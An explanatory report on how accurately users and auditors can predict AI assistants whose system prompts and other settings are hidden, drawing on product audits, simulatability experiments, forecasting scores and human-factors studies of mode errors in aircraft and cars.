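# How well users and overseers predict AI systems with hidden settings

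## What is a hidden configuration, and what does it take to predict a system that has one?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce replies. A reply depends on the user's message and on the system's configuration, which is the group of settings that somebody fixed before the message arrived. These include the instructions to the model, the choice of model, the tools it may use and the safeguards around it. For anyone trying to predict the system, the hidden configuration is whatever part of these settings they cannot see. Users face hidden configurations all the time, and so do overseers, the people responsible for checking what a system does, such as developers, auditors and regulators. Few experiments have directly tested how accurately either group can predict such a system.

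Suppose two people want a waterproof jacket and type the same question. One uses ChatGPT and gets jackets from several makers. The other uses the chat window of a shop called Acme, which runs on the same OpenAI model, and gets Acme's jackets. Acme has placed text before every conversation telling the model not to bring up other stores and to steer customers back to Acme's products if they ask. The jackets are invented, but the instruction comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave and gives this as an instruction the model ought to follow. The Acme customer can guess that the model has such an instruction because the chat window belongs to a shop, but many hidden configurations give no such hint.

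The closest measurement for real products comes from *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 117 shopping questions written by real users and sent each one to ChatGPT's website and, a fraction of a second later, to its API, the access route that software developers use. They did the same with Google's Gemini. On average, the two ChatGPT routes shared only 12.0% of their displayed source websites (shared sites divided by all distinct sites on either list), and the two Gemini routes shared 14.8%. The Gemini website named the same model that the researchers had picked for the API, while the ChatGPT website did not reveal its model to visitors who had not logged in. The researchers do not attribute the gap to a single cause, because settings on the provider's side may differ in several ways at once. The audit measured how much the routes'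 sources differed but did not test whether anyone could predict the differences.

### The layers, and who can see them

| Layer | Who sets it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (text ahead of the conversation that directs the model) | The model's developer and the deployer, each with its own text | Each knows its own text; users usually see neither |
| Personality preset | The developer writes it; the user picks it from a menu | Users see the name, rarely the wording behind it |
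| Model version and automatic routing | The developer; on some plans the user picks a model | Users, in part |
| Reasoning effort (how long the model works before it replies) | The developer sets the amount; some users pick a level | Users see the level's name |
| Tool permissions | The deployer, and the user where the product offers options | Users see the options that the product shows them |
| Safety filters and monitoring | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer |
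| Trained-in conditions (behaviour that training attached to certain situations) | The developer, partly without meaning to | Nobody completely |

A deployer is the company or person who configures a model and offers it to users, like Acme. (OpenAI calls its deployers "developers".) The deployer sees more of the configuration than users do, but not all of it. OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules and system messages above the deployer's text, and the deployer's text above the user's. It notes that deployers may not know that its system messages exist. Users may not know about those messages or the deployer's text. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) points out that personality presets and users' custom instructions sit near the bottom of this ranking, beneath instructions that users can neither read nor change. An outside auditor may see neither the prompt nor the training,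 which leaves only the outputs from whichever access route the auditor tested.

Asking an assistant about its hidden configuration doesn't reliably work. OpenAI wants its models to keep the wording of system and deployer messages private by default, and to refuse to answer when a user probes for confidential instructions. It also wants them not to apply such instructions silently in a way that would mislead the user, but it makes an exception for instructions explicitly marked as confidential, which are the ones a suspicious user would most want to know about. A Lawfare article notes that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes its system prompts while other labs keep theirs private. Neumann and colleagues list several legitimate reasons for secrecy, including protection against people who would use the text to get around the safeguards.

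A published system prompt reveals only part of a model's configuration. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its own values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the text in training and later released the full document. It is more than ten times as long as that model's published system prompt, so someone who had read only the prompt would have missed most of what Anthropic had written to shape the model. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* that some of its specialised models do not fully fit that document. Permissions also vary by customer. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes two access tiers open only to cybersecurity defenders whom the company has approved.

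Hidden settings also change over time. On 9 July 2025 xAI deleted a line from the system prompt of its chatbot Grok that had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. It added a similar line three days later and edited the prompt again three days after that. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 10 January 2026 the company shortened the thinking time for two of ChatGPT's reasoning levels and, by mistake, for a third called Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February, so for 25 days people who picked that level got less reasoning under the same name.

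### Prediction as a weighted average

We write *x* for the user's input, *c* for the configuration and *y* for the system's behaviour. Forward prediction means stating *y* for a new *x* before seeing the output. It differs from detection, which means noticing from the outputs that a hidden instruction is influencing them, and from perceived predictability, which is how well a person feels they can predict the system. A person can score high on one of these and low on another.

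If *c* were visible, the best possible forecast would be P(*y* | *x*, *c*), the probability of each behaviour given both the input and the configuration. Someone who cannot see *c* has to average over the configurations that might be active, weighting each by how likely it is:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>c</sub> P(*c* | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *c*)

To predict a behaviour, a forecaster multiplies the chance that each possible configuration is active by the chance that it produces the behaviour, then adds up the results. Without further information, no forecast does better in the long run.

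The weights depend on the input *x* because the input can select the configuration. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI described an automatic router that moved conversations showing signs of acute distress to a different model from the one handling the rest of the chat. The weights should also depend on the product. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats the company's commitment never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages deployers to follow the same principles but does not require them to. A well-informed forecaster who believes OpenAI will therefore give less weight to the possibility that the model was told to push a brand in ChatGPT than in a third party's shopping assistant, even though the model may be identical.

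Human-factors researchers have produced a similar, non-mathematical list. A mode is one of several states in which a system responds differently to the same input, and acting as if the system were in a different mode is called a mode error. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) write that people working with an automated system need to know which mode it is in, what its goals are and how it turns inputs into outputs in that mode, and when it will switch. They based their heuristics on 120 articles and feedback from practitioners, and say the heuristics still need empirical testing. The list is a sensible account of what someone would need to know to predict such a system, but how much that knowledge helps remains an open question.

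### Three ways to be wrong

People can mispredict a system because they are wrong about which configuration is active. This happened to anyone who relied on Extended reasoning in January 2026, and to anyone who returned to an old ChatGPT conversation after 11 March 2026 without reading the notice that OpenAI had retired the GPT-5.1 models and moved existing chats to newer ones.

A person can also know the configuration and still be wrong about what it does. This is easy to overlook because a system prompt is written in plain language, so its effect seems obvious. *Ad-Chat*, a research system that inserts advertisements into chatbot answers, has two alternative system prompts. One asks for a helpful answer with the product smoothly worked in, and the other asks for a more personal and appealing pitch. According to *GEM-Bench* (2025), the system performed comparably under both on three datasets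 and six measures of quality, though most readers would expect the prompts to produce different behavior. A mild instruction can also have a surprisingly large effect. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a gentle suggestion from the operator was enough to make most of 23 leading models recommend a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price. The same instruction had different effects on different models, and its effect also depended on the user's wording. In follow-up tests on ten open-source models, the most effective counter-prompt a user could add cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average.

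Trained-in behaviour is harder still to predict, because people can read only a statement of what the developer intended. OpenAI says that its Model Spec usually aims up to three months ahead of how its models behave today, and that training can teach things nobody intended and can carry over to new situations in unexpected ways. Anthropic writes that clear rules make a model more predictable, but that it generally prefers to cultivate judgment, even though this makes the model somewhat less predictable. Neumann and colleagues warn that users may also attribute to the model what comes from a system prompt. A customer who decides after an hour with Acme's assistant that "this model is useless at comparing brands" has learned something true about one configuration, but will wrongly apply it to the next product.

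No disclosure removes the randomness of the output. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each of their questions three times. Between two ChatGPT answers to the same question, the overlap in recommended products averaged 0.178, where 0 means no product in common and 1 means the same list. For Gemini it was 0.287. These figures overstate the randomness somewhat, because search results may have changed in the couple of hours between repeats and the count treated two spellings of one phone as two phones. Still, ChatGPT's answers differed from one another about as much as they differed from Google's AI Overviews. So if the two shoppers at the start each show the other a single answer, a difference between the answers is poor evidence that their configurations differ.

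A forecaster could predict the tone of the advice well but its content badly, because the products changed from one request to the next while the manner was far steadier. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference ("my pick would be…") in 79% of its answers that named a product, and Gemini did so in 7% of its own.

### A worked example: brand A

The numbers that follow are invented. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes ChatGPT's advertisements as labelled units below the answer, and reports no known live product that publicly documents an open auction for sponsored content inside the answer text.

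Say that one shopping assistant in five carries a hidden instruction to favour brand A, and that these assistants recommend A 90% of the time. The others recommend it 30% of the time. A user who knows all this but cannot see which kind of assistant is on the screen should forecast

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42,

or 42%. No assistant in the example behaves that way. The forecast is right on average across all of them and far off for each one: too low by 48 points if the instruction is active, too high by 12 if it is not. If the user has to give a plain yes or no, the best policy is to say "not A" every time, which is correct in 58% of cases. With the setting in view, the user would say "A" for the steered assistants and "not A" for the rest, and be correct in 74%. The missing 26% is randomness. (Scoring the percentages themselves, and not only the yes or no, takes a scoring rule, a matter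 for the next section.)

Now suppose the user asks three times and the assistant recommends A each time. The configuration stays the same throughout, and given that configuration the answers are independent. A steered assistant recommends A all three times with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and an ordinary one with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. Weighting these by how common each kind of assistant is gives 0.1458 and 0.0216, so three answers are enough to raise the chance that the instruction is active from 20% to about 87%. The probability that the fourth answer will also be A rises from 42% to about 82%.

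If a subtler instruction raises the rate from 30% to only 40%, the same three recommendations of A leave the probability that the instruction exists at about 37%, and a sensible user would still bet against it. Each recommendation of A now multiplies the odds in favour of the instruction by four thirds instead of tripling them. The subtly steered assistant also names something other than A more often than not, and each of those answers lowers the odds. When both kinds of answer are counted, a user needs about four answers on average to reach 87% with the heavily steered assistant and nearly 150 with the subtly steered one.

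Even full disclosure of the subtle instruction would not help a single shopper predict whether the assistant will recommend brand A. "Not A" is the better guess whether or not the instruction is active, so yes-or-no accuracy would stay at 68%. But if a million people ask the steered assistant, about 100,000 more of them get brand A than would have without the instruction. No shopper will collect 150 answers to one question to detect the instruction, but an auditor could, provided that nobody edits the prompt in the meantime.

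## How are people's predictions of an AI system tested?

The rates in the brand A example were known, so arithmetic was enough to find the best forecast. Researchers need experiments to learn how close real people come to it, and they can use several quite different designs. None of the experiments in this section compared people who could see a system prompt with people who could not. They tested AI systems in a default state, and the studies with human forecasters mostly used small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) instead of chat assistants. Their methods would still work for hidden configurations.

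| Design | What the participant sees | What the participant has to answer | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | A new input, usually after some examples of the system's past outputs | What will the system output? | The system's actual output |
| Counterfactual prediction | An input, the system's answer to it, and an altered version of the input | What will the system answer to the altered version? | The system's actual answer to the altered version |
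| Trait rating | A description of the system, such as its system prompt | How flattering (or cautious, or warm) will it be, on a scale? | A score that researchers measured from its outputs |
| Paid guess | A decision that researchers gave the model many times | What did the model choose on average? | The measured average, with more money for closer guesses |
| Detection | A finished answer or conversation | Was a hidden instruction at work? | Whether there was one |
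| Self-rated predictability | A series of outputs | How well can you predict this system? | Nothing, since the rating records a feeling |

In a prediction test, a prediction is correct if it matches the system's output, even when that output is false. For example, if an assistant would name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the correct prediction is "Sydney".

Trait ratings and paid guesses are predictions about a model's general tendency, so one odd reply affects the results less. But a participant's rating of 5 out of 7 for flattery isn't on the same scale as a researcher's measured flattery score, so the researcher has to convert one to the other or compare only rankings. Payment gives people a reason to think before they guess, but an average can describe a choice the model never makes. For example, a model that gives away all of a $10 bonus half the time and none of it the other half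 gives $5 on average.

A detection test has to include some systems with no hidden instructions, because otherwise someone who flags every system would get a perfect score. Researchers therefore need to measure both how often people flag systems with hidden instructions and how often they flag systems without them. Even a person who correctly flags an assistant may be unable to predict what it will recommend next.

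### Simulatability, from a proposal to a formula

Most of the careful work on prediction comes from research on explanations. A model is simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and researchers use this to judge whether an explanation of the model is good. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tasks. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In their version of counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would need to change for the model to produce a different one. They presented both as simplified tasks that are cheaper to run than real tasks, such as having doctors make diagnoses with the system, and left open how to design simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real ones.

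The forward task is flawed if researchers follow it literally, because many explanations contain the answer. LIME, a method that lists the words or features that pushed a classifier towards its output, also displays a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore showed people explanations for one set of examples and tested them on another. They also changed the counterfactual task so that participants saw an edited input and predicted the output. This is easier to run on a large scale than asking people to invent edits, and the later studies in this section kept that version.

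Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model rated movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, a student might learn that the model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The student then had to predict its rating of "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." (It was still positive.)

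Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise a student could have scored well by judging the reviews sensibly and assuming the model would agree. They also made sure half of the edits changed the model's output, and they required an answer to every question.

Without explanations, the students were right about 70% of the time in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test, where guessing gives 50%. Explanations mostly made no clear difference. Only two of 20 comparisons, which grouped the same answers in two different ways, showed statistically significant gains, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME added 11 percentage points on the income data, and a method that shows a similar example added almost 10 in the counterfactual test. Practice may also have contributed to these gains, because students always got the explanations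 on their second pass through the material.

Explanations in ordinary prose can give away the answer through their wording. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, introduced a measure that controls for this leakage when estimating how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, avoided the problem by testing people on related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Paid annotators read explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and inferred the model's answers to such questions, or marked that the explanation didn't imply an answer. Precision, the share of inferred answers that matched the model's actual answers, was about 80% on yes-or-no questions. To check the test, the researchers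 made models justify the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

The 80% is not a measure of how well people predict these models. Annotators could infer an answer for only about 59% of the related yes-or-no questions, and the rest did not enter the score. Their job was also to work out what the explanation implied, which may differ from what they really expected the model to say. And Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that this kind of test measures accuracy only with explanations, so nobody can tell how much the explanations added. They use a difference instead:

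simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

They also divide the gain by the room for improvement, which is 1 minus the accuracy without the explanation. A normalised gain of 1 means that the explanations made predictions perfect, and a negative value means that they made predictions less accurate.

The same subtraction works for any aid, including seeing the configuration. In the brand A example, seeing the setting raises the best possible accuracy from 58% to 74%, which is a gain of 16 points and a normalised gain of 16/42, or 38%. Randomness in the system makes a higher gain impossible. A low normalised gain can therefore mean that the aid was poor or that the system was noisy, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

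### Accuracy, signed error and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how confident the forecaster was. Suppose a forecaster can see which assistants are instructed to favour brand A, but thinks they pick A 60% of the time when they actually pick it 90% of the time. The forecaster still predicts "A" for these assistants and "not A" for the others, and so has an accuracy of 74%, the same as someone who knows the true rates.

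Signed error, the forecast minus the true rate, reveals this mistake. It is −30 points for the steered assistants, and the minus sign shows that the person underestimated the instruction's effect. But signed errors can cancel, as they do for the user who forecasts 42% for every assistant and whose errors average zero. Researchers therefore have to report signed error separately for each configuration.

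The Brier score handles both problems. It takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, squares the result and averages over many forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. If the true rate is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

Here *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the randomness of the outputs, which no forecaster can remove, and (*f* − *p*)² is the penalty for the forecaster's error. The penalty is zero only when the forecast *f* equals the true rate *p*, so people get their best expected score by stating the rate they believe is correct.

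Someone who knows the rates but cannot see the setting has an expected score of 0.42 × 0.58, or about 0.244. Someone who can also see the setting has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.186. The person who expects 60% from the steered assistants has an expected score 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018 higher than that, or 0.204.

| Forecaster | Forecast if steered | Forecast if ordinary | Accuracy | Average signed error | Expected Brier score |
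|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the setting, knows the rates | 42% | 42% | 58% | 0 | 0.244 |
| Sees the setting, knows the rates | 90% | 30% | 74% | 0 | 0.186 |
| Sees the setting, expects 60% from it | 60% | 30% | 74% | −6 points | 0.204 |
| Sees the setting, treats it as decisive | 100% | 0% | 74% | −22 points | 0.260 |

The person who expects 60% still gets about two thirds of the benefit of disclosure. The person in the bottom row scores worse than someone who cannot see the setting, because the ordinary assistants recommend brand A 30% of the time and a forecast of 0% scores badly each time they do.

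Disclosure improves the best Brier score by only 0.0016 for the subtler instruction (40% instead of 30%). An experiment that scored each forecast against one answer would need a huge number of forecasts to detect so small a difference.

### The feeling of being able to predict

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system seems to its users. They started with 60 candidate statements and cut them to six after expert reviews, interviews and a first study. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. Two statements are about predictability in general, namely that the system behaves predictably and that the user can tell which responses it will probably give. Two are about experience, namely that the user has seen enough responses to predict the system and knows from past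 responses what it will probably give. The last two are about regularity, namely that the user can tell the reasons for the system's decisions and that its behaviour has a consistent pattern. Answers to the three pairs had correlations of 0.88 to 0.90, which the researchers consider strong enough to justify a single overall score.

None of the statements mentions settings hidden from the user. A customer who has used Acme's assistant for an hour could honestly give it a 7 on nearly every statement.

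In the validation study, 200 online workers saw examples from an invented system that sorts coloured shapes into class A or class B. The system came in five versions, which differed in how many examples people saw and how consistently the system treated the same shape. Each participant predicted the class of three shapes and then rated one version. The version accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.25), and the most consistent system was rated 2.0 points higher than the most erratic one. People noticed randomness in this setting, where they had no prior idea of what the answers should be.

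The second study, also with 200 workers, used a real but simple program that rates restaurant reviews by adding up scores for their words. It handles negation badly and rates "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants studied 20 of its outputs, predicted its output for 20 new sentences and then filled in the questionnaire. The program was wrong on half of the new sentences, so a person who gave every sentence its correct rating would have predicted the program's output half the time.

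Six groups of 25 participants used the program without noise. They got no explanation, a heatmap that highlighted the influential words, or a bar chart with the same information, and half of the groups could also try out their own sentences. For two more groups of 25, who got no explanations, the researchers added medium or high random noise to the program. The 20 examples included repeated sentences, so participants could notice if a noisy program gave different answers for the same sentence.

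Among people who did not try their own sentences, heatmaps made the program feel 0.30 points more predictable than bar charts did on the seven-point scale (p = 0.010). The difference between heatmaps and no explanation was 0.22 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The clearest evidence is therefore that how an explanation looks affects how predictable a system feels, although Schuff and colleagues summarise the result more broadly as an effect of explanations. Both estimates control for participants' trust and their scores on an older questionnaire that includes questions about predictability, so they are not the raw differences between the groups' ratings.

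The format of the explanation had no significant effect on how often people predicted correctly (p = 0.24). Compared with no explanation, bar charts improved accuracy by an estimated 4 percentage points and heatmaps by 5, each with a margin of error of about 6 points. Because the groups were small, a modest benefit is still possible.

Noise had the opposite pattern. The paper's coefficients imply that the share of correct predictions fell by about 15 percentage points with medium noise and 17 with high noise, while participants' ratings of how predictable the system felt changed by less than a tenth of a point. Some of the drop in accuracy was unavoidable because nobody can predict random noise, but the ratings should have fallen too.

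Across all 200 people, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how predictable they found the program and how well they predicted it. When the researchers held trust and several other factors constant, people who found the program more predictable did somewhat better, and people who trusted it more did worse. A high predictability rating alone is therefore poor evidence that someone can predict the system.

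Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of the reviews. People can tell that "Tasty food!" is praise, which may make them feel they understand the program in a way that abstract shapes do not. Chat assistants also use ordinary language, so predicting them is probably more like the task with reviews than the one with shapes. However, the researchers did not test a language model, and they do not expect the effects to be the same size in more complex systems.

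### What can go wrong

Many tests use a single output as the truth about what a system does. An ordinary shopping assistant asked the same question twice will give answers that disagree about brand A 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). A researcher who edits the question and compares one answer to each version will mistake many of these chance differences for effects of the edit. Mayne and colleagues collected only one output per input, so they could not measure how much the models' answers vary. Answers may vary less on their yes-or-no classification tasks than on shopping questions, where ChatGPT's repeated answers had few products in common.

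Researchers with access to a model's internals, the numbers it computes between input and output, can look there for a pattern that accompanies a trait such as flattery. They can score people's trait ratings against the strength of that pattern, which does not depend on how one reply happens to turn out, but they first need to check the pattern against actual outputs in the same configuration. Users care about what the assistant writes, and the pattern may be strong even when the reply is not flattering. If people's ratings disagree with the internal measurement, the measurement may therefore be wrong.

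Researchers increasingly use AI systems instead of people to make the predictions. Mayne and colleagues used five language models as predictors and no humans. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used GPT-5 mini and say it is an open question how closely such predictions match human thinking. They also compared explanations by training a smaller model on them. The two methods agreed well about step-by-step reasoning, but their results were only weakly or even inversely related for explanations that fill a template with important words or sentences.

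Chen and colleagues checked their AI predictor against people. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while GPT-3.5 reached only 0.34. On a task about which of two replies a model would prefer, the humans agreed with each other at only 0.27. GPT-4 matched that, but matching such low agreement is weak evidence that it can replace people, and the published results for that task use only GPT-4's predictions. Replacing people with a model is even riskier when studying what ordinary people assume about a product's hidden configuration, because a language model has probably read far more about system prompts than most shoppers have.

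A test of whether an aid helps people predict a system needs a comparison group that gets no aid. Even if the aided group predicts better, the aid may have taught them about the task and little about the system. Hong and Roth gave their AI predictor the step-by-step reasoning of one model, Llama, and asked it to predict other models' answers. The reasoning improved those predictions by about 18 percentage points, compared with 24 for Llama itself, so most of the help came from information about the question.

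### What a direct test would need

A direct test needs at least two versions of one assistant that differ only in the hidden setting, for example with and without the instruction to favour brand A. The researchers randomly assign which version each participant gets and who reads the instruction. People who look for a system prompt probably differ from people who don't, and random assignment keeps that difference from biasing the result. A third group could read an accurate text of the same length, unrelated to brands, in case any extra reading makes people more careful.

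Everyone sees the same example answers and the same new questions, and gives forecasts as percentages. The researchers record the forecasts before running the new questions, so nobody can adjust anything after seeing the answers. They run each question many times in each version. A hundred answers measure a 40% rate to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 to within about 5, so telling the subtle instruction from no instruction takes several hundred answers per version. The researchers have to collect all the answers through the same access route, before the developer changes the model.

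Testing with an even split of steered and unsteered assistants is convenient, but it makes disclosure look more valuable than it would be in a market where one assistant in five is steered. For a forecaster who knows the rates and the share of steered assistants, seeing the setting improves the expected Brier score by 0.09 with an even split and by 0.058 with one in five.

It also helps to ask people separately how likely the assistant is to have such an instruction and how often it would recommend brand A if it did. Their answers show whether a bad forecast came from misjudging which configuration was active or what that configuration does. People who cannot see the setting should give their overall forecasts first, because asking about hidden instructions suggests to them that there may be one.

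## What happens when people lose track of which mode a machine is in?

A universal remote controls the television and the DVD player with the same buttons, so someone who presses the power button to start the DVD player may turn off the television instead if the remote is in TV mode. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) uses this example to explain mode errors in aircraft. It adds that some people, including pilots, get so tired of the problem that they go back to separate remotes. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* describes a mode error as a joint breakdown of person and machine, not simply a human mistake.

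Most of the evidence comes from cockpits and cars, where pilots and drivers could usually read the mode on a display and had some instruction in what it did. Their mistakes therefore show how badly people can predict a machine even when its setting isn't hidden.

### Pilots and automatic mode changes

An airliner's flight management system is a computer that can fly the aircraft along a programmed route from takeoff to landing. It has many modes, and both the pilots and the system itself can change them. If a pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects a mode that holds a fixed rate of climb and sets the rate too high, the system switches to a different mode to keep a safe airspeed. A pilot who doesn't notice the change will go on expecting the chosen rate, which no longer applies. The other pilot can also change the mode by pulling on the control yoke during a climb.

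Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argue that each extra mode gives pilots another way to do a task but also requires them to know how it works and keep track of whether it is active. With automation, pilots can also make a mode error by doing nothing. Confusion about a simple device's mode is harmless until someone presses a button. But a flight management system keeps acting without new input, so a pilot who is wrong about its mode may fail to step in.

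Much of their evidence comes from an experiment with 20 airline pilots, which Sarter and Woods (1993) describe in detail in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were about to finish training on it. Each pilot flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, while an instructor played the co-pilot and air traffic control. The researchers gave the pilots tasks along the way and asked them what the automation would do.

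Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse on questions chosen to test their understanding of the modes.

| Question | Pilots with a complete answer |
|---|---|
| Which mode indications will appear during the takeoff roll? | 5 of 20 |
| At what altitude does the mode for breaking off a landing become available? | 5 of 20 |
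| How can you leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's guidance signals? | 3 of 20 |
| How would you abandon a takeoff at 40 knots? | 4 of 20 |

To answer the question about takeoff indications, pilots had to predict what the system would do. Twelve pilots named one of the two indications and three named neither. Seven pilots did not know any working method for leaving approach mode, which a pilot may have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft.

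### A takeoff abandoned at 40 knots

At the start of a takeoff, the pilot pushes the thrust levers forward and presses a button that hands them to the autothrottle, which automatically controls engine power. The autothrottle starts in a mode called N1, named after a measure of engine speed, and automatically switches to a mode called throttle hold at 64 knots.

| | Below 64 knots | From 64 knots |
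|---|---|---|
| Active mode | N1 | Throttle hold |
| What the autothrottle does | Moves the levers to takeoff thrust | Leaves the levers where they are |
| What happens if the pilot pulls the levers back | They move forward again | They stay back |

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull the throttle levers back, reverse the thrust and brake. They expected the levers to stay back, as they would have at 64 knots. But at 40 knots the autothrottle would have pushed the levers forward again while the pilot was trying to stop, so the pilot also has to disconnect the autothrottle.

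When the researchers asked directly about disconnecting the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised they had left it out. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, because the pilots could explain the mode but had not used what they knew when it mattered. Two more were unsure and suggested holding the levers back by hand in case it was needed. One of the four pilots who had answered correctly thought disconnecting was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen if the autothrottle stayed connected.

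These pilots described a procedure rather than carrying it out. In a real emergency, some might feel the levers move and hold them back, while others might do worse under stress. A mode error is also hard to prove as the cause of a crash. The human-factors company SA Technologies lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a "possible" mode awareness error, in which the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

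### Knowing what the modes do and knowing which one is active

Mode awareness means knowing what each mode does and which one is active. One pilot may read "N1" on the display without knowing that the autothrottle will counteract an attempt to slow down, and another may understand N1 but wrongly think the aircraft has already left it. In the notation for the weighted average, the active mode is *c*, and what the mode does is P(*y* | *x*, *c*). Sarter and Woods found problems with both. Pilots did not fully understand the modes, and the displays gave them raw indications that took effort to interpret, often at the busiest moments of a flight.

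Experiments with drivers have measured the two parts separately. Eom and Lee (2015), in *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles*, tested whether drivers knew which mode was active. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. When it is on but not controlling the car, it can be in either of two waiting states. In the armed state, the driver has to press Set to start it, and the Resume button does nothing. If the driver brakes while it is controlling the car, it enters the cancelled state, where Resume restarts it at the stored speed.

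Some older cars display both states as "standby". A driver who presses Resume in the armed state may believe the system is active. If another vehicle then cuts in, the driver waits for the car to slow down, and it doesn't. This is a small example of a hidden configuration, because the same display and button lead to different results depending on a state the driver cannot see.

Eom and Lee had 40 drivers with little experience of cruise control try three designs in a simulator. Each drive included ten events, such as a car cutting in or a red light. After each event, the experimenter paused the simulation, covered the display and asked which mode the system was in, then uncovered the display and asked again.

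| Design | Correct with the display covered | Correct after looking | Drivers who said they had been confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five modes | 83.5% | 90.0% | 31 of 40 |
| Four modes | 83.5% | 91.8% | 19 of 40 |
| Three modes | 95.5% | 99.0% | 2 of 40 |

Looking at the display helped with every design, but it also caused some new mistakes. With five modes, drivers mistook 35% of armed states for active before they looked and 9% after, but the share they mistook for cancelled rose from 11% to 26%. The display used orange text for one waiting state and red for the other. Some drivers didn't realise that the stored speed beside the text was also a clue, so they could see that the system was waiting but couldn't tell what it was waiting for.

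The three-mode design did best, mostly because Eom and Lee had changed the cruise control itself rather than its display. They removed the armed state, so that switching the system on also activated it, and they made the accelerator cancel it just as the brake does. Drivers no longer had to tell armed from cancelled. Confusion between those two modes accounts for about half of the gap between the four-mode and three-mode designs when the display was covered, and for most of the gap after drivers looked at it.

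The drivers' reports of confusion did not match their accuracy. With the display covered, they named the mode equally well in the four-mode and five-mode designs, but many more of them said the five-mode design had confused them.

Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, studied cars that steer as well as control their speed. Forty volunteers drove a simulator in three sessions over three weeks. The automation sometimes reached its limit on sharp bends, in fog, in traffic jams and where the road markings had worn away, and the driver then had to take over part of the driving. About half of the volunteers had a basic display that showed which systems were on. The others had a richer display, with a cloud that grew and turned from yellow to red as the automation approached its limit, and a message with the cause and instructions for the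 driver. Descending tones and vibrations in the steering wheel signalled the handover.

The researchers used a questionnaire to measure what people knew about the automation in each situation. They also tracked where people looked and how well they drove after the automation handed over. The richer display had a patchy effect:

| Situation | Did people know more about the automation's limits? | Did they drive better after the handover? |
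|---|---|---|
| Sharp bends | Yes, 6.2 against 4.3 out of 10 | No clear difference |
| Traffic jams | Yes, 3.8 against 2.0 out of 10 | No clear difference |
| Fog | No clear difference | Yes, about 0.3 m from the lane centre against 0.43 m |
| Missing road markings | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The two gains in knowledge each come from a single question out of 12, so they are suggestive at best. The traffic-jam score was also still low. Even with the richer display, volunteers leaned on average towards the false belief that the cruise control could brake for any vehicle ahead, however slow, although they had all read a tutorial that took them through a traffic jam step by step.

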